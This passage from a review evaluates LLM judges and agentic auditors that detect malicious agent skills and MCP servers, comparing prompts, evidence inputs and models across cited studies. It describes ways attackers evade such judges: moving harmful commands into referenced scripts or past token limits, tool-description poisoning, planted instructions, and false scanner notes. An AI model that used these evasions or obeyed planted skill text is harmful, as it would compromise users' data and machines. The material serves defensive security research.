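The model probably differed along with the prompt, so the result does not show that this prompt is better than the short ones. Hossain and colleagues cite only OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the zero-shot and few-shot baselines, while their own judges were Qwen2.5-32B, two Llama models and Mixtral-8x7B. Neither paper establishes that the same model ran the short prompts and the long one. A difference in the material each judge received could also have contributed to the result.

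In the same study's comparison of models, Qwen2.5-32B reportedly found vulnerabilities in 95% of skills and Mixtral-8x7B in 35%, with the prompt and the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Switching models therefore made a far larger difference than the examples did.

The 95% figure is doubtful because a judge that flagged 95 of these 100 skills would have flagged at least 17 of the 22 benign ones, yet the benchmark reports no false alarms. The figure may be a count printed as a percentage. The leaderboard paper lists Qwen2.5-32B with the same average scores as the benchmark does, but over 120 skills, of which it flagged 79.2%, or 95 skills. The column containing the 95% puts 10% of skills at high risk, 85% at medium and 10% at low, which adds up to 105%. The leaderboard paper also gives SkillVetBench's judge a precision of 0.96, which is impossible if it raised no false alarms.

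Even if the record of 78 catches and no false alarms is correct, Hossain and colleagues calculate that the true hit rate could be as low as about 95% and the true false-alarm rate as high as about 15%. At those limits d′ would be about 2.7, still above the few-shot baseline. The longer prompt may well help, but finding out would require testing all three prompts on the same model.

The five dimensions also measure a skill's power and exposure, which are different from malice. The leaderboard paper scores a hypothetical skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes the messages the user asks it to delete. It gets 3 for redirection, 2 for sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for reach and 2 for combination, for a total of 7.2. Nothing in that skill is dishonest, yet its score falls in the malicious band. The same applies to windows-control, a real skill that automates a Windows desktop.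 SkillVetBench's judge called it malicious with high confidence, while ClawHub's review called it suspicious with medium confidence. Hossain and colleagues treat such gaps as under-detection by the marketplace, but they could equally come from what the judge's prompt scores.

The benchmark's second stage limits this problem by giving a skill the final label "malicious" only if running it in a sandbox produces a trace of harm. Six skills received this label. But some of the test inputs were attacks. In one session, after an adversarial exchange, an agent using a skill for the social network Xiaohongshu scheduled ten recurring jobs within 29 seconds. This is good evidence that an attacker can abuse the skill, though only weak evidence of what its author intended.

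### Five prompt strategies on malicious Python packages

The broadest test of prompting on a similar task used packages from PyPI, the public registry of Python code. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with five prompt strategies. They ran all but one of the models at three temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in the output). The strategies were zero-shot, few-shot, chain of thought, self-consistency and tree of thoughts. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency repeats this process several times and takes the most common answer. In tree of thoughts, the model explores several lines of reasoning and abandons the poor ones.

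For the verdict on whether a package is malicious, they sampled 103 files, 10 from malicious packages and 93 from benign ones. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect judge. These are some of the results at temperature 0:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Tree of thoughts | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
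| Llama-3.3 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Mean of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The prompting strategy affects scores more than the temperature does. Averaged over temperatures, the strategies range from 0.23 for few-shot to 0.74 for zero-shot, while the temperatures range only from 0.53 to 0.58. No strategy is best for every model. Tree of thoughts makes Phi-4 perform much better and Gemma-4-31B much worse, so a registry can't assume that a prompt tuned on one model will work on another.

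Few-shot examples helped slightly in SkillVetBench but did great damage in the study by Ryan and colleagues, where they caused false alarms. Across all configurations in that study, recall fell below one half in only 1.6% of cases, while precision did so in 51%. Ryan and colleagues put the F1 of a judge that flags every file at 0.14 (the stated mix of files gives about 0.18), and most models scored close to that with few-shot prompts. A judge that flags nearly everything has an extremely low threshold, but its d′ is almost impossible to measure. The F1 scores therefore can't show whether the examples made the models worse at telling malicious files from benign ones or only made them far too ready to flag. The choice of examples may be partly responsible, since a set made up mostly of malicious code could suggest that "malicious" is the expected answer.

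With only 10 malicious files, each miss lowers recall by ten points. Under self-consistency, Qwen-3 Coder's F1 went from 0 to 1 when the temperature rose from 0 to 1. Such a large swing on so few files is a reason to distrust small differences in the table. The collapse under few-shot prompts is harder to dismiss because it appears in 12 of the 13 models.

Ryan and colleagues also gave the models the harder task of identifying which of 47 signs of malice, such as a hidden shell command, were present in each of 370 malicious packages. The prompting strategy affected whether the models only missed signs or also reported false ones. Nearly all responses were of three kinds: some correct signs but others missed; a mixture of correct, missed and false signs; and no correct signs but at least one false one. Among these, responses that only missed signs fell from 26% under the zero-shot prompt to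 6% under self-consistency, while those that mixed correct, missed and false signs rose from 67% to 89%.

Self-consistency thus led the models to name more signs, both real and imaginary. Its mean F1 was only slightly higher, at 0.486 compared with 0.431, and the choice of strategy explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. The effect was therefore close to a pure change in the threshold for naming a sign. This result applies only to naming signs in packages already known to be malicious. When the models judged whether a package was malicious, the choice of strategy made a large difference to F1.

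### Judges with the threshold in the wrong place

A judge can rank skills fairly well and still give poor verdicts. In *LatentTriad*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector, which reads a model's internal state as it processes a skill, with a baseline LLM judge, the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct. On a test set of 5,830 skills, half of them malicious, the judge wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the benign skills but missed 79.5% of the malicious ones.

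Its AUROC was about 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen malicious skill had about an 81% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Calculating AUROC requires a graded score for each skill. One way to get such a score from a language model is to compare the probabilities it assigns to two possible answers, such as "malicious" and "benign", instead of using only the answer it outputs.

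The two error rates give a d′ of 1.15 and a c of 1.40, a very high threshold for calling a skill malicious. The judge usually ranked the malicious skill above the benign one, but it called few of the malicious skills malicious. Taken alone, its F1 of 30.5%, averaged over the five sources of skills, might suggest that the model could barely tell the two kinds apart.

A lower threshold would help less than this suggests. If the bell-curve model holds, a judge with this AUROC and its threshold at the midpoint would catch about 73% of malicious skills and wrongly flag about 27% of benign ones. In the registry of 10,000, it would catch 22 malicious skills and raise some 2,700 false alarms, whereas Yu and colleagues' judge as tested would catch 6 and raise about 240. Neither is much use for automatic blocking, and only a judge that better separates malicious skills from benign ones would change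 that.

On one of SkillScreen's two test sets, Grok 4.3 had an AUROC of 0.614, catching 36% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagging 21% of the benign ones. These rates give a d′ of 0.45, so no threshold would make that prompt and model a good judge of those skills. On the other set, GPT-5.5 had the highest AUROC of the zero-shot judges, at 0.950.

The same prompt also performs differently on different sets of skills. At their default thresholds, the smaller models Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini caught 66% and 56% of malicious skills on one set, but only 29% and 23% on the other. A registry that chooses a prompt using a public benchmark will probably need to test it again on its own submissions.

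*SkillScreen* bases every judge's verdict on the probability that the model reports, so the registry can move the threshold without rewording the prompt. The reported probability may not match how often the judge is right, and Hossain and colleagues say they have not yet checked their judge's confidence against its accuracy. Such a mismatch matters little for setting a threshold, provided that worse skills get higher probabilities and the registry picks the cut-off using labelled examples.

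### Tests that change only the wording

The effect of wording alone on skill auditing is essentially unknown, because few tests change only the prompt's wording while keeping the model, the skills and the evidence fixed. In the comparisons above, few-shot prompts also add information, and self-consistency adds extra runs of the model. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the wording of their rubric and the order of a skill's parts can affect scores, but they give no measurement of the effect.

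General judging tasks, in which language models rate the output of other models, provide better evidence. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items with human labels, presenting each item under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. Because a judge may contradict itself even on an identical prompt, the study compared each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement when the same prompt was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction met the study's own standard for practical importance. Ratings on an ordered scale were the least stable. Registry labels that run from clean through suspicious to malicious may therefore also be sensitive to wording, although none of the items in the study was a skill.

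Within a single family of models, size did not predict which judges were stable. One judge seemed less sensitive to wording when it ran inside an agent program than when the researchers called it directly. This was because its verdicts had become noisier. Its agreement with itself on repeated runs of the same wording fell even more than its agreement across wordings.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used a much smaller test, with two judges, ten questions and 20 trials of each. One prompt began by calling the model an impartial judge. The other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions, so the two differed in slightly more than wording. The change affected how often the judges reversed themselves between trials and, for several questions, which answer won the majority. Inconsistency increased most on questions that were already borderline. In a skill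 registry, the borderline cases would be skills like the Roku controller, which has an honest purpose but poor disclosure, and far less often skills that plainly steal passwords.

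## How the evidence shown to the judge changes the verdict

Even with a good prompt, a judge can only assess the material it receives. An auditor may give it the extension's description, the main instruction file, the whole package, selected passages or a summary from another program. Each choice hides different information, so the same model can reach different verdicts on the same skill even when asked the same question.

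### What each input hides

Suppose the dishonest version of Nightly Backup keeps its author's upload address in a script, while the honest version's script reads the address from the user's settings. The two versions have identical descriptions and SKILL.md files, so a judge that reads only those cannot tell them apart.

A judge that sees only descriptions can catch tool poisoning, because agents read those descriptions when they choose a tool. But it can't check whether the code does what the description promises, and it may raise false alarms, as happened in the comparison for VIPER-MCP, an auditor of MCP servers. The detector in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) gives the model each tool's description together with its code. The place where a server registers a tool often contains only part of that code, so the detector also collects the helper functions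 the tool can reach and any sensitive calls. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 4,556 skills and reports 84.8% precision and 96.5% recall in detecting behaviour that goes beyond the description, whether or not it is malicious.

A judge that reads only SKILL.md can miss harmful commands stored in other files. *SkillScreen* tested this by moving the harmful commands in malicious skills into a script that SKILL.md refers to and making the remaining prose neutral. Its trained detector's recall fell from 96.6% to 67.5% at the default threshold. A prompted judge limited to SKILL.md would not see the moved commands either. Length limits can also hide evidence. The detector and the LLM judges in that study saw at most the first 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of a file, so an attacker could put the harmful lines after that point.

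The whole package contains the upload address, but the judge has to find it. Studies of vulnerability detection in ordinary code suggest that extra material can make models less accurate. In *Representation Matters* (2026), models did worse with source code plus a graph of its structure than with the graph alone. When prompts were too long, the system had to drop examples or cut text, and even when everything fitted, the extra code sometimes led the model to focus on the wrong function. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) added code from related functions and found no consistent benefit. In one set of 12 comparisons, three differences were statistically significant, and in all three the results were better with less context.

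Some auditors also supply material from outside the package. For example, Holzbauer and colleagues score whether a skill's described function fits its repository's documentation and code. But *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that details such as the author's identity, commit messages and earlier verdicts can bias a model's judgement of code. ClawScan receives a skill's provenance and moderation history, so it may be open to the same bias.

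Selected passages are easier to read, but the judge doesn't receive anything the selector discards. The judge can also miss an attack whose steps look harmless separately. A structured summary can connect those steps if the program that wrote it detected each one.

### How Behavioral Integrity Verification builds its evidence

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compare the capabilities a skill declares with those it has. Their system, BIV, uses one list of 29 capabilities for both, including reading credentials, running shell commands and telling the agent to hide something from the user. It works as follows:

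1. BIV divides the skill into metadata, code and instructions according to content. An order such as "always invoke this skill" counts as an instruction even if it appears in the metadata.
2. A parser and a language model read the metadata and list the declared capabilities, D.
3. Code analysers and a language model list the actual capabilities, A. The Python analyser follows data from one function to another, while the JavaScript and shell analysers look for patterns within one file.
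4. A filter checks that each capability a model reports comes with a real quotation from the skill. This removes 5.7% of the reported capabilities.
5. BIV compares the two lists. A∖D contains undeclared capabilities, and D∖A contains declared capabilities that the skill never uses. BIV also records chains such as downloading a file, saving it and running it.
6. Fixed rules turn this evidence into a risk level from low to critical.
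7. A judge reads the evidence along with the raw skill and answers "safe" or "malicious".
8. If the risk level is high or critical, BIV labels the skill malicious even if the judge called it safe.

The judge has to decide whether a mismatch is malicious, because it usually is not. Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry. Their classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to causes other than malice, such as poor documentation or leftover template code.

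The evidence is also imperfect. Two people checked 150 mismatches, and in at least 87.7% of the 122 cases where both reached an answer, the evidence supported the capability BIV had reported. A panel of three models estimated that BIV finds only about 65–70% of the capabilities it should. BIV also records that a skill sends data over the network, but not where the data goes. The destination separates the legitimate version of Nightly Backup from the one that steals data, so the judge would still have to find the address in the raw skill.

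### One judge with and without the evidence

Wu and colleagues tested BIV on 906 skills, 404 malicious and 502 benign. They compared it with a single-pass audit, in which the judge read the raw skill in one call, and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge for both. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The single-pass audit had an F1 of 0.812, with a precision of 0.989 and a recall of 0.688. BIV's F1 was 0.137 higher.

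| Skills | Auditor | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Single-pass judge | 278 of 404 | 3 of 502 | 0.812 |
| All | BIV | 375 of 404 | 11 of 502 | 0.949 |
| Real-world only | Single-pass judge | 14 of 44 | 2 of 410 | 0.47 |
| Real-world only | BIV | 28 of 44 | 10 of 410 | 0.68 |

Of BIV's 97 additional catches, 83 were among the 360 malicious skills that Wu and colleagues generated with two published methods. The real-world malicious skills came from a published list of 157. The researchers could retrieve only 56 of these because most of the original repositories had disappeared, and they removed 12 of the 56 as possibly mislabelled.

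BIV also flags skills more readily. On the full benchmark, it discriminates better (d′ rises from 3.00 to 3.48) and has a lower threshold (c falls from 1.01 to 0.28). On the real-world skills, d′ rises only from 2.11 to 2.32, while c falls from 1.53 to 0.81. If the bell-curve model holds, a single-pass judge with its threshold lowered to match BIV's false-positive rate would catch about 56% of those malicious skills, compared with BIV's 64%. Much of the real-world gain may therefore come from the lower threshold, and 44 skills are too few to measure the rest of the gain with any confidence.

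At these real-world rates, in the registry of 10,000 skills with 30 malicious ones, the single-pass judge would catch about 10 malicious skills and raise about 49 false alarms, while BIV would catch about 19 and raise about 243. The extra catches are probably worth the extra false alarms if people review the flags, but not if the registry blocks every flagged skill automatically.

### Changing the judge model

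Wu and colleagues also ran BIV with four other judges:

| Judge | F1 on all 906 skills | Real-world malicious skills caught, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.949 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.946 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.940 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.889 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.882 | 27 |

Sonnet caught ten more real-world malicious skills than Opus, with almost the same F1. Wu and colleagues recommend Sonnet when missing a malicious skill is worse than doing an extra review, but they chose Opus for their main results because of its F1 and low false-positive rate. The false-positive rate was 2.2% for Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure comes from a single run, and there are so few real-world skills that the order in the last column could easily change.

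The models' overall scores differ by only 0.067, about half of BIV's gain over the single-pass judge. The override probably narrows this gap, since it labels any skill with a high risk level "malicious" whichever model is the judge.

In *SkillScreen*, no rule overrides the judges, and the choice of model matters more. Given the same prompt and text, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 66% of malicious skills on one test set and Grok 4.3 caught 68%, but Haiku wrongly flagged 2.9% of benign skills and Grok wrongly flagged 28.0%. GPT-5.5 caught 72% and wrongly flagged 0.7%.

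### Judging only the passages that draw attention

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* tests whether a judge needs to see the whole text. Its system, Locate-and-Judge, is based on the idea that a planted instruction can work only if the model reading the skill attends to it. Attention is the set of numerical weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the model's processing.

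A parser first splits the skill into passages such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A small model with half a billion parameters then reads the whole skill with a prompt about understanding its instructions, which doesn't ask whether the skill is malicious. The locator adds up the attention each passage receives and keeps the highest-ranked ones. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges each of these passages with a little of the surrounding text, and the system flags the skill if any passage scores above the threshold.

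The researchers set the thresholds on separate skills and then tested 141 others, of which 21 contained planted attacks:

| Passages judged | Malicious skills caught | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 of 21 | 47.6% | 0 of 120 |
| Top 5 | 11 of 21 | 52.4% | 0 of 120 |
| Top 10 | 12 of 21 | 57.1% | 0 of 120 |

Recall did not fall when the judge read less, because the locator seldom discarded the attack. It ranked the planted passage in the top five for 18 of the 21 skills and in the top ten for 20. Most misses happened when the judge had the right passage but classified it as harmless. A simple keyword search also ranked the attack in its top five for 18 skills, but extending it to ten passages found no more, because it cannot select a passage that contains none of its keywords.

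The top-five and top-ten versions could probably use lower thresholds, which may explain the slight rise in recall. Every additional harmless passage is another chance for a false alarm, so a judge that reads all the passages may need a higher threshold to avoid one. If the scores and threshold stayed the same, a judge that reads fewer passages couldn't catch more skills.

The test is too small to show that selection improves recall, since each step in the table is a difference of only one skill. The 95% confidence interval for the top-five version's recall runs from roughly 30% to 74%. There were no false alarms among the 120 benign skills, but the true rate could still be about 3%.

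The same researchers found a larger difference on marketplace skills. Of the 131 skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious, Locate-and-Judge had flagged 109, while the same judge had flagged 81 when it read the full text. The gap was widest for the 82 skills that hid their purpose, of which Locate-and-Judge flagged 68 and the full-text judge flagged 37. The researchers think that pages of ordinary documentation dilute the harmful part when the judge reads everything.

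These are not true recall figures, because the reviewers examined only skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged. Locate-and-Judge also produced 23 of the confirmed false alarms, compared with 7 for the full-text judge, so it may have flagged skills more readily. It missed 22 malicious skills that the full-text judge caught. In 13 of these, the harmful command was a one-line installer that the parser had not separated from the surrounding text.

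Selecting the evidence does save money. Locate-and-Judge sent the judge 660 tokens per skill instead of 1,878, which cut the cost of scanning nearly 135,000 skills from about $76 to $34.

### Compact models with guided evidence

Some organisations want to audit private code on their own machines, which can run only compact models. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. Each model first read the skill directly and then worked with guided evidence.

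The SKILLLITE system starts with fixed analysers that search every file for sensitive operations, hidden payloads and attempts to control the agent. A compact model then reads SKILL.md and lists the capabilities the skill's purpose would require. SKILLLITE combines this list with the analysers' findings and the lines around each finding in a report, which the model uses to decide whether the skill's behaviour is justified.

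F1 rose in all 15 combinations of model setting and benchmark, by between 9.2 and 73.6 percentage points. The false-positive rate also rose in 14 of them. In these examples, each cell gives the result for direct reading and then for guided evidence, and d′ is calculated from the published rates:

| Model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 E4B, SkillTrustBench | 64% → 96% | 16.3% → 5.0% | 0.739 → 0.966 | 1.3 → 3.4 |
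| Gemma4 E4B, MalSkillBench | 47% → 87% | 0.4% → 5.1% | 0.641 → 0.905 | 2.6 → 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B without reasoning, MalSkillBench | 43% → 83% | 3.3% → 22.9% | 0.592 → 0.805 | 1.7 → 1.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, MalSkillBench | 6% → 31% | 0.1% → 6.0% | 0.108 → 0.455 | 1.5 → 1.1 |

With the evidence, Gemma became much better at separating malicious skills from benign ones on SkillTrustBench. DeepSeek's F1 on MalSkillBench rose by 21 points with no gain in discrimination, so the evidence only made it more likely to flag skills as malicious. Mixtral's F1 quadrupled even though its discrimination got worse. The evidence can clearly help a compact model, but a higher F1 alone does not show that the model discriminates better.

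Gemma detected 4% of 157 malicious skills found in public registries when it read them directly, and 74% with guided evidence. Its false-positive rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Most of the malicious skills it still missed contained sensitive behaviour that seemed to fit their stated purpose.

Giving the model only part of the evidence could be worse than giving it none. When Ou and colleagues removed the analysis of the skill's purpose, Gemma's recall on SkillTrustBench fell to 29%, less than half its recall when it read the skills directly. It wrongly flagged only 0.2% of benign skills, so it had become very conservative about flagging anything. A compact model apparently gets little from a list of sensitive operations unless it has worked out what the skill needs to do.

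### What the comparisons isolate

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between their two arms to structured evidence, since the judge model is the same in both. But BIV also makes extra model calls, gives its judge a different prompt and can overrule the judge. In one of their cases, only the override produced the correct verdict. A skill for editing presentations declared only file access, but one line in a 38-kilobyte script opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine. BIV's analyser found the hidden code and rated the risk high. The judge had this evidence and still called the skill safe, as did the single-pass judge.

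BIV's published results come from using the evidence and the override together. Running the same judge with the evidence but no override would show how much of the gain comes from each. Ou and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the final decision to the model, but their prompt for guided judging also includes a policy on when sensitive behaviour counts as malicious. Unless the prompt for direct reading contains the same policy, the two prompts differ in wording as well as evidence. The locator experiment keeps the judge model fixed and changes mainly the amount of text, but its test set is very small.

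The best-controlled test of evidence used ordinary code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, changing only the notes supplied from an analysis program. For the two models tested with all the true notes, accuracy rose by 0.02, a difference that could be chance. This may be because the functions had at most 150 lines, so the notes revealed little that the models couldn't see in the code. True evidence can add more in a skill package, where the harmful line may be buried in a long script.

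False notes had a larger effect, mainly when they claimed that a missing safety check existed. These notes lowered one model's detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%, and four other models lost between 13 and 19 points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes raised it because the model searched for the check and found it.

This is a risk for registries that show scanner reports to their judge, as ClawHub does. A clean report from a scanner that missed an attack could act as a false assurance, although it is less specific than a claim about a particular line. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success with a separate model call that checked each note against the code and marked the false ones before the audit. When the notes were false assurances, this check raised one model's accuracy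 by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant.

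## Agents that explore, probe and red-team an extension

BIV and SKILLLITE set in advance what their judges will read. An agentic auditor chooses what to read at each step. When auditing the dishonest version of Nightly Backup, it could follow a reference in SKILL.md to the script that contains the author's upload address, or it could decide that it had read enough and never open the script.

### Three designs

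Some agentic auditors read a repository in steps, using tools to list, open and search files without running the extension. Others divide the audit among several agents, so that one might look for known malicious patterns while another compares the documentation with the code. Others send test inputs to a running system and judge the output. One product can combine all three approaches.

An auditor can test the running extension alone, for example by calling an MCP server's tools directly, or test a running agent that has the extension installed. In security, red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails.

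### What red-teaming an agent measures

Red-teaming an agent shows how that agent responds to an attack, but it does not establish whether an extension is malicious. A malicious skill is still malicious even if a cautious agent refuses its instructions, and a careless agent may do damage with a benign skill after a hostile request.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attack's success depends on the agent. The researchers built malicious MCP servers and connected them to several host programs, the applications in which an agent runs. One server had misleading instructions in a tool description. With GPT-4o as the model, this server's attack succeeded in all 15 trials in a host built on the fast-agent framework, but never in the code editor Cursor. When the researchers gave the fast-agent host Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell from 100%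 to 6.7%.

The agent between the tester and the server can also mask a weakness in the server. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a server whose git tool would run commands hidden in a file path. The agent kept rewriting the hostile path into a harmless one, and the test took eight rounds to succeed. A tester who stopped after the first round would have wrongly recorded the server as safe.

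*SkillSentry* (2026) runs each task twice from the same starting state, once with the skill and once without. It surrounds the agent with decoy credentials, private files and services that suit what the skill claims to do. A harmful effect counts as a finding only if the agent completed it, it did not occur in the run without the skill, and it lies outside the authority the skill declares. These conditions tie the effect to the skill, although an honest author's bug could also meet them.

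*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) profiles a skill's capabilities, generates tasks that target them, runs the tasks in a sandbox and labels the skill from the record of those runs. On 100 OpenClaw skills, it detected malicious ones more reliably than the static tools it was compared with, especially when the attack was hidden or depended on context. But a skill that behaves well on the generated tasks may still do harm on other inputs, so a clean run is much weaker evidence than a run that shows harm.

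Truong-Le and colleagues give the same warning about the sandbox in their system. It blocks dangerous actions, such as sending data out, and records each attempt as evidence, so the auditor can detect the harm without letting it happen. But the agent in the sandbox chooses which actions to attempt, and if it never tries the step that would trigger the attack, the sandbox has nothing to block or record.

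### AI-Infra-Guard's static and dynamic modes

AI-Infra-Guard is an open-source toolkit from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, and ClawHub lists it among its scanners as A.I.G. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe two modes for auditing MCP servers. The static mode works on source code in three stages:

1. An agent explores the repository and builds a description of the project.
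2. A second agent reads the code and looks for flaws.
3. A third reviews the candidate findings, removes those it considers false alarms and writes the report.

Within a stage, the model reasons about what to examine, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats, up to a fixed number of steps. Its tools include a file reader restricted to the repository and a command shell, which it uses mainly to search for text. When the context window fills up, the program replaces older steps with a summary. The auditor can therefore work through a repository larger than its context window, but its later decisions depend partly on what the summary includes.

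The dynamic mode tests a live server without access to its source code. It lists the server's tools with their descriptions and input formats, picks out the dangerous ones and sends several test inputs for each type of threat. The prompt tells the model to judge only the server's response, because the auditor wrote the hostile input itself and that input is not evidence about the server. For example, the model should report a reply that contains a database's contents, but not the attempt to break into the database.

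Each mode can miss things the other would catch. If Nightly Backup were a remote MCP server, both versions might reply "backup complete", and the dynamic mode could not detect where the files had gone. The static mode could find the address if it had the code. Tool poisoning, by contrast, puts the attack in the tool description, which the dynamic mode can read without source code.

The prompts list the threats to look for as natural-language rules. The static mode has ten, including rules for command injection, credential theft and tool poisoning. Each rule defines a problem, describes the code that indicates it and lists conditions under which the model must not report it. Yang and colleagues devote much of each rule to these exclusions because, in their experience, the main failing of LLM auditors is reporting too much.

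Under all the static rules, the model should report only flaws that an attacker can trigger remotely. This makes sense for vulnerabilities, since a command that only the computer's owner can trigger is a small risk. It works less well for malicious code, because a server that steals files as soon as it starts needs no remote attacker, and a model that applied the restriction too literally could fail to report it.

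Like SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard has protections against text planted to influence its verdict. Its system prompt tells the auditor to treat files and responses as untrusted data and never to drop a finding or end the audit because of instructions in them. The surrounding program adds tool results to the record only as data, so a planted sentence cannot add a task or mark the audit as complete, though it could still affect the model's judgement.

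### The skill scanner and its base model

AI-Infra-Guard has a separate scanner that checks skills without running them. A program first indexes the package and searches for clues such as encoded commands or attempts to read stored keys. An agent then explores the files with a restricted set of tools and compares what the skill does with its stated purpose. The agent can look up web addresses and file hashes in Tencent's threat-intelligence service. It rates the skill as normal, suspicious or malicious, using "suspicious" for risky behaviour whose intent is unclear.

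Yang and colleagues ran this scanner with nine base models on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark from the same laboratory, and kept the audit instructions fixed. These are four of the results:

| Base model | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Mimo v2.5 | 94.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% |

All nine models caught nearly every malicious skill, but their false alarm rates differed greatly. The published rates exactly match a test set of 390 malicious and 166 benign skills, which would mean that Gemini wrongly flagged 2 benign skills and GPT 5.5 flagged 31. Evidently, different models apply different decision thresholds even when given identical instructions.

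The high recall needs independent confirmation. The laboratory also collects the scanner's mistakes and uses them to revise the scanner's prompts and rules. If any of those mistakes came from the benchmark's skills, the scores would overstate how well the scanner does on new skills.

### SkillProbe's three phases

SkillProbe divides the audit of a skill among several agents. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, describe three phases.

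The Gatekeeper runs several checks in parallel for malicious code, dependencies with known vulnerabilities and permissions that make no sense for the skill. Some checks use fixed rules and others use a model. A "BLOCK" from any check blocks the skill.

The Alignment Detector compares the documentation with the code, much as BIV does. One agent lists the capabilities that the documentation declares, another lists those that the code implements, and a third puts both lists into the same vocabulary. The lists may match, or the documentation may declare capabilities that the code lacks, omit capabilities that it has, or both.

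The Flow Simulator looks for skills that are dangerous in combination. It labels the risky outputs each skill can produce and the risky things it can do with its input, then applies nine rules to the labels. One rule pairs a skill that outputs credentials with a skill that sends data over the network, since together they could leak the credentials. The agent must quote the code or documentation behind each finding. Despite its name, this phase uses only labels and text, so a finding means that an attack looks possible, not that it has been observed.

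The worst result in any phase determines the verdict, which is approved, conditional or rejected. "Conditional" covers minor discrepancies and anything that needs human review. A quick mode runs only the Gatekeeper and the Alignment Detector.

Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe with eight models on the 20 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. All eight models rated one skill, nano-banana-pro, conditional. GPT-5.2-Codex and Nex-N1.1 rated no other skill conditional, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated eight others conditional. Across all models, the other 19 skills received 18 conditional verdicts, including Sonnet's eight. The average audit took between 18.5 seconds and nearly five minutes, depending on the model.

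Guo and colleagues take the shared verdict on nano-banana-pro as a sign that SkillProbe reliably identifies high-risk skills. Supporting that conclusion would require human labels, which the study doesn't have. Eight models that follow the same instructions could make the same mistake, and Sonnet's extra flags could be real problems or false alarms.

The study's larger results have the same weakness. With the Nex-N1 model, SkillProbe rated 30.4% of 2,500 popular skills conditional and approved another 59.8% with minor findings. Guo and colleagues say that over 90% failed rigorous auditing, but this includes the 59.8% that SkillProbe approved. They also report that 499 risky skills form one connected network. They link any two skills that share a type of risk, even if neither could pass data to the other, so much of the connection comes from how they defined a link.

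### Where an operator can steer

An operator can steer an agentic auditor by setting the target description, the list of threats, the objective and the stopping rule. AI-Infra-Guard also has a module for red-teaming deployed agents through conversation, which includes all four controls.

| System | Target description | Threat list | Objective | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard on MCP servers | Project summary or list of live tools | Ten rules in static mode, one set of instructions per threat in dynamic mode | Report real flaws, with remote triggers required in static mode | The agent declares the stage complete or reaches the step limit |
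| AI-Infra-Guard on deployed agents | Profile of what the agent can do | Four attack playbooks | Make the agent leak data, misuse a tool, obey planted text or exceed its authority | One confirmed case of a type, or the step limit |
| SkillProbe | Declared and implemented capabilities | Gatekeeper checks and nine rules for combinations | Find malicious patterns, mismatches and dangerous pairings | A "BLOCK" from the Gatekeeper, or the end of the chosen phases |

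In all three, the auditor writes much of the target's description during the audit, so an early mistake can misdirect the rest of the work. The red-teaming module first questions the agent to find out what it can do. If the resulting profile doesn't list a capability, such as fetching web pages, the module sends at most one light test for attacks that depend on it. This saves money but would leave any capability the agent conceals almost untested.

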